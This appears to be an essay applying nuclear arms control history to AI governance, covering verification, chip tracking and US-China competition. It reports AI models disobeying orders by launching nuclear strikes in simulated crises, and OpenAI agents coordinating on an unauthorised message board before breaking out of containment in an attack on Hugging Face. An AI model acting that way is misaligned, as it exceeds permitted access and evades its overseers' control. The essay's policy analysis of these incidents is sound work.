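Fujimoto and Benz's main argument is about verification. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can show what an AI system will do. Researchers can partly trace how a model reaches its answers, but not well enough for rival governments to accept the result as proof. Only AI researchers are likely to develop better methods, so Fujimoto and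 Benz want them to work with arms control diplomats from the start.

They also cite experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. In a 2024 study, all five models tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study found catastrophic behaviour in twelve newer models, some of which disobeyed orders by launching nuclear strikes. These results are a reason not to give such models authority over weapons. They are weaker evidence about how armed forces would use AI, because the models were acting out scenarios and the earlier ones are long out of date.

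Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for a treaty, since governments are still working out what they want from military AI. They suggest starting with confidence-building measures, in which countries tell each other more about their systems without accepting limits on them. That is a realistic first step, but researchers cannot take it without their governments.

AI company employees also have limited control over how armed forces use the companies' models. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to allow unlimited military use of its technology. The Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", while OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to TechCrunch's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen*.

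## Which lessons carry over to advanced AI

Governments built or paid for nearly all the technologies in the eight historical cases, and most were weapons. Private companies build frontier AI and sell it to the public, so a lesson carries over only if the reason it held then also applies to AI.

### How AI differs from earlier technologies

Zaidi and Dafoe list most of the differences below as limits on what we can learn from nuclear history. Each difference weakens some lessons but not others.

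| Difference | Lesson it weakens | Lesson that still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies develop AI | Persuading one leader can start or stop a programme | Officials prefer advice that serves their existing aims |
| Civilians use it widely | A government can give up a technology it hardly needs | Narrow, cheap limits are the easiest to win |
| Anyone can copy the software | Controlling scarce materials controls the weapon | Secrets leak within a few years |
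| Compliance is harder to check | Inspectors can count what a treaty limits | Treaties without inspections are easy to violate |
| Experts dispute the risk | A network of experts can give leaders one agreed account | A split lets officials pick the advice they like |
| More capability may always pay | Rivals can stop once each is able to retaliate | Rivals reject terms that lock in the other side's lead |
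| Nothing like Hiroshima has happened | A shock makes radical proposals respectable | A proposal has to be ready before the crisis |

Private ownership of AI changes whom experts have to persuade. An opinion article in Mint calls it the crucial difference between AI and the atomic bomb, because the US government started and oversaw the whole bomb project. Roosevelt could speed up the work by giving Vannevar Bush an order, but a president who wants slower AI development has to restrain several competing companies. Genetic engineering is a better precedent here, because its 1976 guidelines did not bind companies that could do without federal grants, and AI companies can also do without them.

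AI's wide civilian use weakens the comparison with nuclear technology less than critics suppose. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where the line lay between peaceful and dangerous uses. Critics often say this line is clear for nuclear technology and absent for AI, but governments had to negotiate it. They adopted the safeguards they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

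Röhrlich also doubts that Hiroshima simply convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments took more than a decade to create the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and several people involved in the early negotiations thought the spread could not be stopped. Hiroshima led Stalin to speed up his nuclear programme. An AI disaster might likewise convince some governments that they need more powerful AI.

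AI development has no natural stopping point, and this is the hardest of its differences from nuclear weapons to overcome. A country that can certainly destroy its enemy after being attacked gains little from another thousand warheads. Arms control theorists could therefore tell both sides they had enough, but nobody has a similar argument for AI.

### Hatz's review and the Manhattan Project comparison

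Researchers have compared AI with nuclear technology often enough for someone to review the results. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that used nuclear history or strategy to draw lessons for AI, then followed up the reference lists. The review covers 43 studies in four problem areas:

- the early development of a transformative technology
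- international security and strategy
- international institutions and agreements
- domestic safety regulation

Hatz's main finding is that the nuclear comparison can help even where the technologies differ. Nuclear strategy provides concepts such as deterrence for describing how rivals behave. Failures serve as warnings, and so do successful policies that would not work for AI. For example, many of the studies discuss an "IAEA for AI", and most of those point out that software is much harder to monitor than uranium. The radical plans of the 1940s also make it respectable to discuss equally radical plans for AI.

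The argument about warnings is the most convincing. But Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without making recommendations or engaging with a nuclear case. The review therefore mostly covers work by people who found the analogy useful, and it cannot show how often the analogy misleads governments.

A 2026 article in War on the Rocks argues that comparing AI to nuclear weapons is misleading. In 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI, and the US energy secretary later called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The article points out that Congress can impeach a president who misuses nuclear weapons, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, but voters don't choose the heads of AI companies. Armed forces also keep nuclear weapons under guard, whereas AI companies make money by distributing their models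 as widely as possible.

These objections apply mainly to people who use the Manhattan Project as a model. The comparison is useful in the article itself, where it shows that AI lacks the controls that nuclear weapons have, and this supports Hatz. But Hatz's point about radical plans applies to crash programmes as much as to international control, because history can make either look respectable. Germany had given up on a wartime bomb before the Americans spent most of the money, which weakens the Manhattan Project as a reason to race.

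### Private warnings

Einstein had to tell Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. Today's leaders have heard about the dangers of AI many times, often from the heads of the companies building it, so another general warning would add little. Experts who have a leader's attention would do better to ask for a specific measure that an official can order and later check.

A government can evidently accept almost all of a warning about AI without committing anyone to act on it. According to The Indian Express's *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 covers models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. Under it, developers should check safety during training, but the framework is only guidance and gives no outsider the right to inspect their work. Dario Amodei's September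 proposal would instead combine evaluators inside each company with checkpoints that take effect when a model shows specified dangerous abilities. An official could find out whether the evaluators had access and whether the company observed the checkpoints.

In a report, the think tank IFP turned the July appeal by AI company employees into numbered recommendations. Under one of them, the United States would use its talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures. This is more useful than the appeal alone, though officials would still have to decide which measures to prepare.

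### Official committees and the race with China

A committee like PSAC, the former White House science panel, could help a president judge AI companies' self-interested claims. It would need a legal right to examine unreleased models, access to intelligence on China, and members who own no shares in AI companies. Its most valuable task might be to find out whether the United States is racing China because of a mistaken belief about China's progress.

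The missile gap is a reason to judge a rival more by what it has built and can build next than by its stated ambitions. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian finds that Chinese models have consistently been months behind American ones over the past year, and that Americans often exaggerate China's advantages. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into useful computing. Of 100 Chinese-born researchers who worked on AI at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

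Some Chinese executives agree that they are behind. At a conference described in The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*, the head of Alibaba's Qwen models put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20 per cent. Executives there estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much computing infrastructure as China. Tencent's chief AI scientist was more hopeful and thought China could catch up within three to five years.

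China's aims are less clear. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' focus on other kinds of progress to both government policy and industry constraints. But Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reports that DeepSeek wants to at least double the size of every department to pursue AI that exceeds human abilities, and that Zhipu is raising money for the same goal.

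The race is therefore real, unlike the one with Germany after 1942, but the fear that China is about to win looks exaggerated. This judgement should change if a Chinese model matches the best American ones on newly written tests, or if intelligence agencies find far more advanced chips in China than expected. A growing American lead despite heavy Chinese spending would strengthen it.

Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. Until someone sets a figure, no evidence about China can settle whether the lead is large enough, and American companies may keep accelerating whatever the evidence shows, as the missile programme did after 1961. If the lead were eight months, a three-month pause would reduce it to five, assuming China kept up its pace. The lead might shrink by less, because Chinese companies that train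 their models partly on the outputs of American ones would have less to copy.

### Public evidence

Outside scientists could measure fallout in children's teeth without anyone's permission. Outsiders can also test AI models that companies have released, but the most dangerous behaviour may appear first in models that only the company can access.

In the July attack on Hugging Face, for example, tens of thousands of OpenAI's agents set up an unauthorised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and formed teams before they broke out, according to War on the Rocks. Hugging Face could have told the public about the break-in, but only OpenAI had the records of how the agents organised it. For this route to work as well as it did for fallout, companies would have to give such records to independent researchers after serious incidents, and the law would have to protect employees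 who reported incidents their companies kept quiet.

### Networks in government

Arms control theorists had about twelve years between their first books and the missile defence treaty. AI researchers probably have less time. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A network of experts that wants influence therefore needs people in government before its ideas are finished.

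It also needs a theory of when each side has enough. The best-known attempt in Hatz's review is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues modelled on nuclear deterrence. They argue that if rival powers can sabotage each other's data centres, none can expect to dominate the others by building a much more powerful AI, so none should try.

Hendrycks's scheme has a serious weakness because it requires a country to attack before its rival's project succeeds. Under nuclear deterrence, a country can wait because it can strike back after an attack. Hendrycks's scheme gives both sides reasons to strike early and to hide their best data centres, and the arms control theorists spent a decade trying to remove that kind of pressure. Hatz cites another researcher, Boudreaux, who thinks a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability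 in AI would mean.

### Contacts across borders

The United States and China have already reached two official agreements on AI. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November their presidents agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the understanding was easy to reach partly because it doesn't require anyone to prove compliance.

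Unofficial contacts could help fill this gap, as the Pugwash meetings did for missile defence. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), who come from several countries including China, look for ways to turn broad safety goals into claims that each side could check. Such contacts would also need to include engineers from the leading companies, because few academics have worked on the largest systems.

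There is some sign of interest in Beijing. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November the Communist Party's theory journal warned that rapidly improving AI could threaten human survival. The journal's article did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own view.

### What AI verification can detect

Most plans for a treaty would limit the number of calculations a company may use to train a model, because the chips that do them are physical objects. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into watching known data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones, and they think the first two are feasible. Inspectors can cut a data centre's power as a last resort, and only a few companies make the essential parts.

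Hidden chips are harder to track. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to their owners, but it identified the buildings for only 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten think closer investigation could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Whether anyone could find those depends on how many are in one place. The table counts chips in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and its last column assumes that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second.

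| Chips at one site | Power | What an observer would see | Time to do 10²⁵ calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large data centre, difficult to conceal | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Far more cooling equipment than a building that size needs | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years |

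Satellites can usually find undisguised sites down to about 10,000 chips. Whether this is good enough depends on how large a training run the treaty allows. Published proposals would ban runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. Even 100,000 hidden chips would need most of a year to exceed the highest limit, but 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building could exceed the lowest in a month. Better algorithms also reduce the computing a dangerous model requires, so a treaty would have to keep lowering its limit towards the range where detection fails.

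The figure of 10,000 chips comes from a single analysis, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Given what happened to the Geneva experts of 1958, who relied on a single explosion, negotiators should want more tests before they base a treaty on this number. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but a government that disguised a site might hide 10,000 chips or more.

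*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check the location of chips that a country has declared, by timing how long each chip takes to answer a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip's owner can delay the answer but cannot speed it up. The method does not reveal what the chip is doing.

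Methods for checking what a chip does are less developed. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples of possible checks, such as whether a data centre is running a model that passed agreed tests. Lawfare explains how a country could allow such checks without revealing secrets. It would run agreed code on its private data, and its rival would see only the result and proof that the right code had run on the right data. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a scheme that would need special hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides had verified. Neither government would have to trust the other's chips, but someone would first have to build and test this equipment.

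Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, concludes that with early preparation, checking AI could be about as hard as checking nuclear weapons was. That seems plausible for very large training runs. Limits on research would be much harder to check, because a few people can work out a better algorithm without a large data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 methods, including ways to find secret projects, but they are still only candidates.

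### Sharing safety methods with rivals

A country may want its rival's AI to be safe for the same reason that the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union on coded locks for nuclear weapons. In a 2024 study, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared American efforts to work with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety, some of which failed. According to Hatz's summary, the results depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. Engineers can explain a simple idea in a conversation, but to share a complex system they have to work together closely, and each side then risks revealing how its own weapons work.

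A further difficulty with AI is that a safety method can also make a model more capable, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) discusses. For instance, companies train models on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the models better behaved but also much more useful. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) therefore suggests that it may be safer to cooperate on incident reporting and risk management procedures than on technical methods.

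This is sensible advice for now, but it may be too cautious about containment. Explaining how agents escaped from a test environment, and which barrier would have stopped them, is fairly simple and adds little to a rival's capabilities. Each country would benefit if the other's agents stayed contained. Tools for examining a model's internal workings are closer to Ding's difficult cases, since engineers might need access to the model to use them well.

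### Self-restraint and the fear of speeding AI up

Unlike the biologists of 1974, AI companies considering a pause have to worry about competitors. Mistakes are also harder to undo, because once a company publishes the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can copy them. A joint pause would require relief from antitrust law and a way for companies to check on one another. They could use the same tools as governments to do this.

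Experts may also speed up a technology by drawing attention to it, as the British bomb report did in 1941. General warnings about AI are less likely to have this effect, because governments and investors already know that AI is powerful. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings. Warnings that China may get ahead are more dangerous, because they give companies and officials a reason to hurry.

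The usual reply is that if careful people abstain, less careful ones will build the technology anyway. Anthropic makes a national version of this argument when it says democracies must lead in AI. The argument has some truth, since Joseph Rotblat's resignation did not slow the atomic bomb. But every competitor can say the same about the others, and if they all act on it, they all go faster. Hatz also describes a model of technology races in which spending on safety can increase the danger, because developers feel able to release immature systems sooner.

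The reply is stronger for some kinds of work than for others. If careful researchers refuse to work on verification or outside testing, competing companies have little reason to do it in their place. If they refuse to build the most capable models, competitors will still build them, though perhaps more slowly, and a delay would give people working on verification more time.

Companies that build such models to influence how others build them could say in advance what would make them stop. Amodei has partly done this. In a passage that Qian quotes, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. He also wants their lead to be "as large as possible", but does not say when it would be large enough.
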